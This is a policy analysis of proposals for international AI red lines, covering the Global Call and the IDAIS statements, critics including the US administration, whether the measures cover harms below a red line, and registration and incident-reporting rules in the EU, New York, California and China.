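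The London participants were also much more specific about checks. They strongly agreed that independent evaluations should be required before a company deploys a model. They also proposed that companies renting out computing power should log and disclose large AI jobs, and that developers should make cryptographic commitments. To make one, a developer records a model's capabilities and limits before release and publishes only a digital fingerprint of the record, so that anyone can later detect a change.

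Another proposal would create a market for oversight. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, and licensed private organisations would work out how to test models against it and certify them. A developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. Regulators would need fewer experts of their own, but developers who could choose and pay their certifiers would have an incentive to pick lenient ones.

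The participants sided with the Global Call on what should come first. They widely agreed that durable enforcement could develop only after governments had set red lines and some basic commitments. Yet many warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical verification. Both views may be right, in which case the red lines would be symbolic at first, and the report does not estimate how long that would last.

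A separate session covered serious AI incidents, the subject of The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). The organisers treat these incidents as evidence that a system is approaching a red line or that governments need a new one.

### How the FAQ changed

The FAQ listed eight examples of red lines at the launch and ten by July 2026. One of the new examples would prohibit AI systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. The other concerns children and is the only example with its own oversight procedure. It would ban sexual abuse material and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors, and require child-rights impact assessments before anyone deploys a "child-facing" system and continuous monitoring afterwards.

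These measures closely follow the London discussion. Participants there compared them to the rules for medicines and argued that testing before release is insufficient because harm to children builds up over time. They also wanted independent audits, which the organisers left out of this part of the FAQ. Others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's freedom of expression. The new text does not make clear which products count as child-facing. A talking toy clearly does, but a general chatbot that twelve-year-olds use for homework might not.

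The example on cyberattacks also became more precise. At the launch, it covered the uncontrolled release of systems able to disrupt critical infrastructure. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now adds cases such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can systematically repair them. Researchers could at least try to measure whether a system can do this.

The organisers also added the Chemical Weapons Convention to the list of precedents. Its verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, making it a much better example of enforcement than the Biological Weapons Convention, which remains on the list without a caveat. Other additions include the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons. Smaller states and campaigners secured these two treaties without the largest military powers, which supports a different strategy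 from seeking the lowest common denominator: a coalition of willing countries could adopt stricter rules than the United States and China would accept. However, it would have little direct authority over the frontier developers based in those two countries.

The sentence about the three pillars is the same, word for word, as it was at the launch ten months earlier.

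## Critics who find the measures too weak or too intrusive

Some critics think the red-line statements ask for so little that governments can safely ignore them. Others think the proposed oversight would give international officials too much power over AI. Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made both complaints in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He warned other governments against joining international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The two complaints are compatible, since a text that is symbolic as written can still lead to institutions that a government would find intrusive.

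### Words without duties

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* complained that the Global Call's organisers had left the details to governments, which is "kinda the hard part". It gave domestic surveillance as an example. Some American intelligence officials were reportedly annoyed that AI companies would not let them use AI tools for it. A government might endorse a text against "unacceptable risks" but refuse one that named domestic surveillance.

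Mashable's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N* (2025) called the Global Call a "very nonspecific declaration" and suggested that its vagueness may keep the signatories united. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI will soon surpass people, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that it won't. Mashable also listed Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but it mistook the personal signatures of a few employees for corporate commitments. Neither company is on the campaign's own list.

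The signatories could read the word "robust" very differently. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models, signed the call, and so did the chief scientist of OpenAI, which is trying to build them. PauseAI might take robust enforcement to mean a power to stop training runs, while OpenAI might take it to mean an outside check on thresholds the company already has. Stuart Russell told reporters at the launch that companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", according to The Verge. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. That would be a conditional halt to work that some of his fellow signatories do for a living, and the call's wording allows his reading but doesn't require it.

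In the comments on the campaign's launch post, one reader replaced "red lines" with "good governance" and found that the call meant much the same. The reader then made up three red lines, against AI that threatens many jobs, spreads inaccurate claims or takes water from dry communities. The reader considered all three terrible policies with no clear trigger, yet they fitted the campaign's definition as well as its own examples did. If the definition cannot exclude bad prohibitions, governments can learn very little from a signature about which prohibitions the signatory wants.

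The IDAIS statements are less open to this criticism. Futurism found the Venice signatories clear about what needed doing but "relatively vague" about the risks themselves, almost the reverse of the complaint about the Global Call. The signatories had listed five prohibitions in Beijing six months earlier, but the Venice text does not repeat them.

The Beijing signatories gave a budget figure for safety research, but IDAIS gives no value for the compute or capability thresholds above which developers would have to register their models. An official drafting a law from this text would know what to measure but would have to choose the numbers. The signatories also did not estimate what auditors or an international body would cost, or set a date for governments to have them in place.

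Other critics want faster and more practical action. Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Responding to world leaders at the UN in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had signed the Global Call, so supporting a general appeal evidently does not rule out wanting more than general appeals. The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, likewise want urgent international legal work to follow the warnings from company leaders.

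In reply to a reader's comment on their launch post, the organisers said that the call was only a first step and that the second was finding the best red lines. They accepted that many thresholds would be arbitrary, but argued that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also have to pick a number, such as a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe per year, and that having a threshold matters more than its exact value. The comparison overstates how well AI risk can be measured, because engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, and nobody has a comparable method for a language model. The organisers also counted about 300 media mentions as a success even if the policy never came about, which suggests that they wanted publicity for the idea as well as a treaty.

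The campaign has a better reply when critics compare the call with current practice. At the launch, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society said that companies' own safety policies "fall short for real enforcement". Yet the FAQ for *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites those policies as evidence that red lines can be made precise. It quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyberattack ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. That rule is more exact than anything in the call, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it. The campaign wants rules this precise to be enforced from outside, but it has not yet drafted the rules or a way to enforce them.

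### What the landmine campaign had

Appeals have led to binding rules before. The organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty as one precedent. Six non-governmental organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in 1997.

The landmine campaigners' original appeal was also short, but it was specific. They wanted states to stop using, producing, stockpiling and trading antipersonnel mines. They also asked for an international mine-clearance fund, with contributions from the countries that had produced and spread the mines. The Global Call's organisers can fairly argue that a statement of principles comes before a treaty, but the landmine campaigners named the weapon they wanted to ban before there was a treaty.

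The campaigners against landmines also found a government willing to take over the project. Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, had produced only restrictions on mines. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban. Austria prepared a draft, and negotiators in Oslo could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. The Global Call also sets a deadline, but no government has offered to host a signing.

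The Mine Ban Treaty gave each member four years to destroy its stockpiles and ten years to clear its minefields, with possible extensions for clearance. Members report on their progress every year, but the treaty has no standing inspectorate. This might encourage the Global Call's organisers, since it shows that states can accept firm duties before they accept inspectors. But the destruction of an AI model would be harder to verify, because an army can count its mines and blow them up in front of witnesses, while a government could keep a copy of a model it had promised to destroy.

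Mines were also killing and maiming thousands of people a year, many of them civilians, and most armies could manage without them. The AI campaigners want to prevent harms that mostly haven't happened yet by restricting a technology that the largest powers consider vital. China, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. A ban can achieve a great deal without the major powers, but it can lose members when a neighbour outside the treaty becomes dangerous.

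A proposed ban can stall if it stays in a forum that requires consensus, as the talks on autonomous weapons show. These weapons select and attack targets without human control, and the Global Call includes them among its examples of red lines. The talks take place under the same convention that failed to ban landmines. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules at a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Every member has to agree, and arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The conference ended with the talks extended for two more years, and they may produce only optional rules.

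Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Tegmark complained that states had agreed just to talk for a fourteenth year. The autonomous weapons campaigners had much of what the AI red-line campaigners lack, including a fairly well-defined subject, a standing forum and dozens of supportive governments, but they had no way to bypass the countries that objected.

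### The American case against international control

The United States government is the most consequential critic of international oversight because it could keep a treaty from covering many frontier developers. Kratsios presented its case to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, two days after the Global Call launched. Yoshua Bengio briefed the same meeting.

Kratsios said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that excessive regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He preferred to rely on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and independent nations. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations"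 that hold up progress.

This argument relies heavily on dismissing existential risk. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the administration's opposition to global rules with its doubt that AI poses risks large enough to merit them. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe far-fetched will see even a cheap inspectorate as a waste of money, while the IDAIS scientists will accept considerable costs because they consider catastrophe a serious possibility. Better drafting of the measures would not settle that disagreement.

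The argument about power deserves more attention from supporters of the measures. An international body that could stop any laboratory in the world would hold enormous power, and governments could try to take control of it. Its inspectors, some of them from rival states, might also learn how to copy the models they inspected. These dangers would remain even if Kratsios were wrong about existential risk.

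The administration has repeated its position several times, in increasingly combative language:

- **February 2026.** At the Delhi summit, where the Global Call's organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines, Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI".
- **June 2026.** Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was open to working with allies on particular security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).
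- **22 September 2026.** President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported.
- **23 September 2026.** Kratsios told the Security Council that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him in favour of "permissionless innovation".

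The administration mainly objects to foreign or international authorities compelling American companies to do anything, which is a narrower position than the slogans suggest. In the last of these speeches, Kratsios said that his government was working with frontier developers on testing new capabilities and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Helberg's exception for particular threats seems compatible with much of the London statement, which concentrates on cyberattacks and biological weapons and does not propose a new international body.

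The companies are less hostile to cooperation. At the same Security Council meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged countries to work together on the risks, according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). They would not necessarily accept an international licence. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further that week and called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

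### Who would gain and who would lose

In Delhi, Kratsios added the economic argument that focusing on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and keeps developing countries from taking full part in the AI economy. He gave no figures, but the claim about incumbents is plausible. Writing a safety case and paying auditors could cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, which can spread the expense over far more customers. The IDAIS scientists partly answer this by limiting the heavier duties to models past an early-warning threshold, which few small companies are likely to train. The Global Call's organisers suggest licences for "advanced" systems without defining the word, so the objection applies more strongly to their proposal.

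His claim about developing countries is weaker, because several of their governments have asked for more international oversight. In the 2025 Security Council debate, Panama's foreign minister called for international standards that ensure independent auditing of AI systems. Sierra Leone's representative argued that a global framework was needed to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding "such immense power". They also worried about being shut out, but blamed the concentration of the industry.

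Russia raised a different objection. Its representative supported a coordinating role for the UN but attacked the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris as closed formats whose documents do not reflect everyone's views. He asked who would decide which uses of AI are responsible, and expected it would be the same small group of countries. This is a problem for the Global Call's organisers, who suggest starting with a "coalition of the willing" from the G7's process on AI. A small group could move faster, but countries outside it could reject its red lines as rules written by rivals.

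China also wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised "digital hegemony" and said that technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Chinese support may make a UN body less attractive to Washington. CSIS notes that America's AI Action Plan, a 2025 White House strategy, includes a policy of countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The Global Call's organisers cite the same plan as a hopeful sign because it calls for better ways of evaluating AI. They also list Vice President Vance, without quoting him, among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. But Kratsios credited Vance with trying to move the international discussion "from safety to opportunity".

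Supporters of the Global Call deny that red lines would hold back useful AI. Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO told CIVICUS that the purpose is "preventing catastrophic misuse". Russell called it "nonsense" that people who want AI for medical diagnosis must also accept systems that could destroy the world. He is right that a hospital does not need an AI that can build biological weapons. But he defends the prohibitions without addressing the burden of oversight, which would also fall on developers whose models never cross a red line.

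That loss could be very large by Russell's own account. In a paper that Mashable describes, he proposed four red lines, including a ban on false and harmful statements about real people, and wrote that no large language model could be shown to comply with them. He would still set the requirement, as would the article on the OECD's site, even if people could no longer do whatever useful work they do with today's chatbots.

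Both sides also appeal to the history of nuclear power. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that the world had abandoned a source of abundance for decades and should not let fear lead it to do the same with AI. The London signatories drew the opposite lesson from Chernobyl, that an industry can lose the public's trust for a generation after one disaster. If they are right, some delay now could prevent a much longer one later. But the history does not show how likely an AI disaster is, or whether these measures would prevent it.

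### Where the evidence could settle something

How much national independence a country should give up for safety is partly a matter of values. But the critics and the supporters also disagree about facts:

- Do the measures cover AI systems that cause harm without coming close to a red line, or only the few that approach one?
- Would registers and incident reports show governments dangers that they cannot already see?
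- Can developers of current models produce evidence of safety that a regulator should accept? If none can, a strict duty to prove safety amounts to the halt that some critics want and others fear.
- Could outsiders verify compliance, and could anyone punish a violation, without the central control that the United States rejects?
- Have governments or companies adopted any of the measures since the scientists proposed them, and did they make them compulsory?

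## Whether the measures cover AI that stays short of a red line

A red line prohibits one thing and does not change the rules for anything else. One objection is that people will come to treat anything short of the line as acceptable, much as many drivers treat the speed limit as the normal speed. A company could advertise that its chatbot crosses none of the internationally agreed lines, and legislators who had ratified those lines might feel that they had dealt with AI.

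None of the signatories wrote that AI short of a red line is safe, and Stuart Russell has explained why nobody should infer it. According to Gu (2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*), he told a finance forum in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to easily write down what "safe" means, but that people can write down some things they definitely don't want. On this view, a model that avoids every red line meets a minimum standard but may still be dangerous in ways nobody listed.

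The Global Call's organisers were less careful. The FAQ for *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says that red lines would prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue", which could suggest that anything short of a red line is safe. The organisers also want to build on the thresholds for intolerable risk in the companies' Seoul commitments, which implies that a risk below the threshold is tolerable.

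### Measures that need a line and measures that don't

The measures can be sorted by whether they would still apply if a statement had no red lines. Without red lines in the Oxford statement, developers would no longer have to prove to regulators that their systems will not cross them, and nothing would trigger the shutdown of every copy. But developers would still have to give the authorities comprehensive risk assessments and their risk-management policies, which the version on CHAI's site asks for. Auditors would still examine information security and model safety, and governments would still track incidents.

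Almost every measure in the Beijing statement depends on the red lines. IDAIS asks for governance "to ensure red lines are not breached", domestic rules to prevent breaches, and tests that can detect them. Registration and research funding are the main measures that would remain if the red lines were deleted. The objection that the measures miss AI that stays short of a red line therefore fits the Beijing statement better than it fits the statements from the other dialogues.

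Only some of the Venice statement's measures depend on red lines. Monitoring after release, incident databases, reports on the use of AI in critical systems and the engineers' duty to the public would all make sense without them. The safety case is harder to classify. A developer must make one only if its model passes an early-warning threshold, which exists because of the red line. But the safety case must then show that the system's design is safe, which is a broader claim than that it will not help anyone build a weapon. A model with advanced virology capabilities might therefore have its other faults examined too, while a model with the same faults but without those capabilities would not.

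The Global Call's FAQ includes assessments and monitoring for child-facing systems in an example of a red line, but these measures apply however far a system is from the other lines. The licences and safety audits for "advanced" systems might also cover AI that stays short of a red line, depending on what the auditors examine. The three pillars for a treaty all serve the prohibitions.

The organisers' publicity makes the dialogues look more narrowly focused on the red lines than they were. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes the Beijing measures as ways to ensure that nobody crosses the lines. IT-Online's news article *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) introduces the Venice safety framework in the same way. It leaves out the engineers' duty and the reports on critical systems, which are two of the measures that best answer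 the objection.

### The two tiers in the Venice statement

According to IDAIS, models below the early-warning thresholds "require only limited testing and evaluation", while models above them need more rigorous assurance. This partly answers the objection because scrutiny increases before a model reaches a red line.

In 2024, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly suggested yellow warning lines alongside red ones. A year later, according to Concordia AI, his laboratory and Concordia published a framework with early-warning indicators for seven kinds of risk, and researchers used it to assess 18 models. One of the seven is persuasion and manipulation, which is not among the five red lines on the Beijing list, so a system of warning levels can cover risks that the original lines do not.

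But part of the objection still applies to the two tiers. The early-warning threshold is itself a bright line, so a developer has good reason to keep its model just below it. A model's tier also depends only on how close the model is to a red line, not on how many users it has or how much harm they report.

IDAIS may have used "only" to mean either that limited testing is enough to show that a model is far from a red line, or that authorities should not ask for anything more. The first reading is more likely, since the passage is about keeping systems from crossing the lines, though a company's lawyers would prefer the second because it would limit what authorities could require.

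The statement is also unclear about audits. In one passage, the signatories want states to require regular testing, with independent audits before release, and then add an option "for models exceeding early-warning thresholds". This suggests that the audits also cover models below the thresholds. But the summary near the start asks for audits of "these safety assurances" after describing safety cases and the monitoring of highly capable systems. A government that followed the summary might not require audits of lower-tier models.

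Limited testing could leave a dangerous model in the lower tier if a government relied on benchmark results alone. The second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, warned that such results cannot reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

### A chatbot just under the threshold

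An AI system can harm people without crossing a Beijing red line. Suppose regulators set the early-warning threshold for biology at reliable help with five out of ten difficult laboratory steps, and a chatbot with 200 million users can reliably help with only four. The chatbot also gives wrong medicine doses, and hospitals treat several hundred people a month as a result. Some teenagers have become so attached to it that they have stopped seeing their friends.

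The table shows what would happen if governments turned every request into law. It assumes that the chatbot is above the registration thresholds and counts as "frontier" or "advanced", terms the signatories did not define.

| Text | Duties that would apply | Effect on the wrong doses |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Registration, outside audits, risk assessments, predictions of behaviour, incident tracking, proof that the chatbot will not cross a red line | Authorities would probably find out about them |
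| Beijing | Registration, proof that the chatbot will not cross a red line | Probably none |
| Venice | Registration, proof about the red lines, limited testing, probably monitoring after release, possibly an audit | Monitoring could reveal them, and engineers who knew would have a duty to protect the public |
| Shanghai (summary) | Safety evaluations, red-teaming, monitoring before and after release | Evaluators might find them if they looked beyond deception and loss of control |
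| Global Call, signed text | Compliance with whatever lines governments agree on | None |
| Global Call, FAQ | Licence, safety audit, and a child-rights assessment with monitoring if the chatbot counts as child-facing | Depends on what the auditors examine |

The Oxford measures work best here. The Oxford signatories were also worried about harms already happening, and IDAIS mentions the compelling misinformation that frontier systems produce. Their request for predictions would be particularly useful, because a developer that had forecast a few dosing errors would have to explain why hospitals were seeing hundreds. But the signatories asked for a shutdown only when a system crosses a red line, so the authorities would know about the wrong doses but gain no new power to make the developer correct them.

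The Beijing signatories wanted governments to have ways to act against "dangerous models". The rest of the statement suggests that they meant models close to a red line, though an official could argue that a chatbot that puts hundreds of people in hospital is also dangerous.

The Venice signatories wanted monitoring of highly capable systems "as they become more widely adopted", so the chatbot's popularity would matter under their measures. If hospitals used the chatbot to plan prescriptions, the authorities might also learn of it through the reports on critical systems. The automatic check on whether a safety case's assumptions still hold would not apply, because the developer never had to write a safety case.

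The official summary of the Shanghai statement, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, calls for rigorous evaluations of "advanced AI models" and has no lower tier, so the chatbot might face more testing before release than under the Venice measures. The London statement would not address the wrong doses, because its signatories concentrated on what Tsinghua IIIS calls "societal-scale harms stemming from AI-enabled attacks".

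How well the measures cover the teenagers depends almost entirely on the FAQ. Its child-rights assessment would cover them if regulators decided that a general chatbot is child-facing. Otherwise, the chatbot would be subject only to the general measures that apply to the wrong doses, and those were not written with children in mind.

The example also shows a weakness in how the tiers deal with catastrophic risk. The chatbot's help with four laboratory steps may not "substantially increase" any one user's ability to design a weapon, which is the threshold for crossing the Beijing line, but 200 million people can ask for it. A stronger model that only fifty vetted laboratories can use might be less dangerous overall, yet its developer would have to provide a safety case and the chatbot's developer would not.

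### Whether ordinary law can deal with the rest

Defenders of red lines can reply that the signatories never set out to deal with wrong doses. The Global Call's organisers write that the lines' "primary purpose" is to prevent the most severe and potentially irreversible harms, and the Beijing statement opens with catastrophic and existential risks. The Biological Weapons Convention leaves food poisoning in restaurants to other laws, and a red-lines treaty could likewise leave the chatbot to medical regulators and the courts. A treaty that tried to cover every harm would probably also lose the support of governments that can agree only about catastrophes.

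History gives this reply some support. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 left anti-vehicle mines legal, but it did not make governments lose interest in restricting other weapons. Many of the same campaigners and states secured a ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

Supporters of red lines can also ask for more ordinary rules. At a forum that Concordia AI held during the World AI Conference, a speaker made five suggestions, including red lines, tiered governance and ways of identifying AI-generated content.

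The reply works well for the Beijing statement but less well for the Global Call. The Global Call's signed text lists "mass unemployment" and "widespread disinformation" among the dangers of AI, so its signatories were not warning only of sudden catastrophes. Red lines are badly suited to preventing mass unemployment, because it could happen through thousands of firms each replacing a few workers, without any one system doing something that a government could sensibly prohibit.

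The organisers' workshop in London tried to cover more harms by discussing more red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas, including psychological exploitation and "human rights & justice". More lines can help when the harm is a distinct act, such as generating an image of child abuse. They are less useful for the teenagers in the example, whose dependence grows over months of conversations that each look harmless.

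Ordinary law also works only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to its cause. A patient who took the wrong dose may never tell the doctor where the advice came from. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report found that, for the vast majority of risks, there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI's harms are. Incident tracking and monitoring could give medical regulators some of the evidence they lack. If governments adopted the red lines but dropped these general measures, they would be relying on ordinary law without enough information to apply it.

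### Wording that would settle the matter

Negotiators could add one sentence to avoid implying that AI is permitted if it stays short of a red line: "Nothing in this agreement implies that an AI system is safe or lawful because it does not cross a red line." The Global Call could have included this sentence, even though it is only four paragraphs long. The sentence would make it harder for companies to use the red lines as a defence, but it would not reduce the number of wrong doses.

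To do that, governments would need to set duties for registered models in every tier. They could require a risk assessment before release, incident reports afterwards, and continuous monitoring once a model had more than a set number of users. The Venice sentence could then require only limited testing *for red-line abilities* for models below the thresholds, in addition to these general duties. Authorities would also need the power to order a repair or withdraw a feature when the reports showed serious harm. For the teenagers, the FAQ could replace "child-facing" with "likely to be used by children", which would cover a general chatbot.

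A measure can apply without anyone first deciding how close a system is to a red line. In an open letter from October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the other signatories called for containment standards and a registry of security incidents for advanced AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). A developer would have duties as soon as its model belonged to that class. Those duties would not cover the chatbot unless it could also carry out cyberattacks, but legislators could define another class by how many people use a model.

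## Registering models and reporting incidents

A government can require companies to register their models and report accidents without first deciding where to draw the red lines. That makes these two measures easier to adopt than most, and by late 2026 the European Union, China, California and New York each had a version of at least one of them. Their laws are far more precise than the IDAIS statements, but none requires quite what the signatories wanted.

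### What the signatories left blank

The IDAIS-Oxford statement proposes requiring registration of the creation, sale or use of models above a "certain capability threshold", but it doesn't name the capability or the level. It also doesn't specify what the developer must file, which office receives the filing or what happens to a developer that doesn't file. The duty to register would extend to derivatives, which are models that somebody has altered, often through further training on their own data. A hospital that adapted a powerful open model to summarise patient notes might therefore have to register, and so might the firm that sold it the software.

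The Beijing statement dropped sale and use from the registration proposal and added training runs. It allowed the threshold to be based on either compute or capability, but again gave no figure. It called for registration "immediately" but said only that "we" should act, without naming a government. IDAIS meant the register to help governments stop dangerous models from spreading. For that, a filing would have to show at least where the model runs and who has copies, but the signatories did not list what it should contain.

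The Venice signatories put registration and their other emergency measures into agreements between states, which would give a government some assurance that its rivals will register their developers too. IDAIS also came closest to naming an authority, since each country's AI safety authority would carry out the commitments. The statement still doesn't specify the threshold for registration or what a filing must contain. Its only penalty, restricted access to markets, would apply to breaches of the agreed standards, and it sets no fine for a developer that fails to register.

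More detailed proposals already existed. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford statement, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, proposed national registries for models above a threshold of both size and capability, set slightly above GPT-4. GPT-4 at least gave officials a model to compare others with. Such a threshold can quickly become outdated, though, and many small, cheap models have since surpassed GPT-4.

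The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports a discussion among 36 experts in London. It recommends that public registers of AI in high-stakes fields record each system's developer, the organisation using it, its intended use, its known limitations and its history of changes. Regulators would also receive confidential records of how developers use the most powerful systems internally before release.

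### How to count a training run

Developers count training compute in arithmetic operations, and a common estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. That makes six.

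Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. The company would pass the European threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and the state threshold after about 42 trillion.

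Compute is a useful measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, since they have to choose the model's size and book the computers in advance. Registration with a compute threshold could therefore work today. It would be harder for an official to check a developer's figure, especially if the computers are abroad.

### Why compute and capability come apart

Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Many large models use a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count towards the estimate. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is less than a third of the European threshold. With better data and newer methods, that model could still be more capable than the 400-billion-parameter one.

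Developers also improve models after this main stage of training by rewarding correct answers, giving the models tools and letting them work longer on each problem. The simple formula doesn't count any of this. A narrow model can also be dangerous at a much smaller size, which is why President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

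A fixed compute threshold also works less well over time. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more and more ordinary models, while better methods allow dangerous ones to stay below it. The chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI raised the first problem in a document on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They wrote that the threshold had applied to a handful of models when the law passed, and cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They suggested that the European Commission raise the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest their classification, and explore thresholds that take account of capability.

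A capability threshold is closer to what the signatories feared, but developers can't test a model before it exists. They can extrapolate from smaller models, but they predict average performance better than a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. Under the Oxford proposal, a company might not learn that it should have registered a model's creation until after it had created the model. The registration requirement would also give the company a reason not to look very hard for the capability.

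The Beijing wording is better because a government could use both thresholds. A developer would register a large run before training because of its compute, and would register a smaller model later if tests showed a dangerous ability. But the signatories wrote "compute *or* capability", so a government that used only one threshold would also meet their request.

### What the law required by late 2026

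The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the Beijing proposal. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can come before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and one of its criteria is the number of users, so it can include a small but popular chatbot.

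Under New York's RAISE Act, companies have to register themselves but not their training runs. The Act applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They have had to register since November 2026, before the Act's main duties begin on 1 January 2027. The filing identifies the company and its owners, and it gives officials a contact and legal power over the company. But officials could have guessed most of the companies' names, and they will not learn from the filing that a new model is in training.

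California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not create a register. Its strictest duties apply at the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

China's filing system instead depends on public release. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said all generative AI models there must go through registration and a safety assessment before public release. The government's interim measures on generative AI are narrower, requiring filing only for services offered to the public in mainland China that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. They exempt models that a company only develops or uses itself. A small chatbot may therefore need to file when a very large model used only inside a laboratory does not. This suits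 a government concerned about what people read, but it would miss a model that crossed a Beijing red line before release.

| Law | Registration or notice | Incident reports | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, within two weeks | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from November 2026 | Safety incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
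| California, SB 53 | None | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million per violation |
| China, interim measures | Public services that can influence opinion | Illegal content | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension of the service |

The developer of the example model, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would have to notify the European Commission if it offered the model in the EU. The model would fall below the New York and California thresholds. In China, the need to register it would depend on whether the public could use it.

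There is little evidence that the scientists influenced these laws. The only claim of influence comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four founders of the dialogues. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies. He named no law, and he was praising his own project. China's interim measures cannot have come from IDAIS, because they took effect in August 2023, two months before the first dialogue.

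### What counts as an incident

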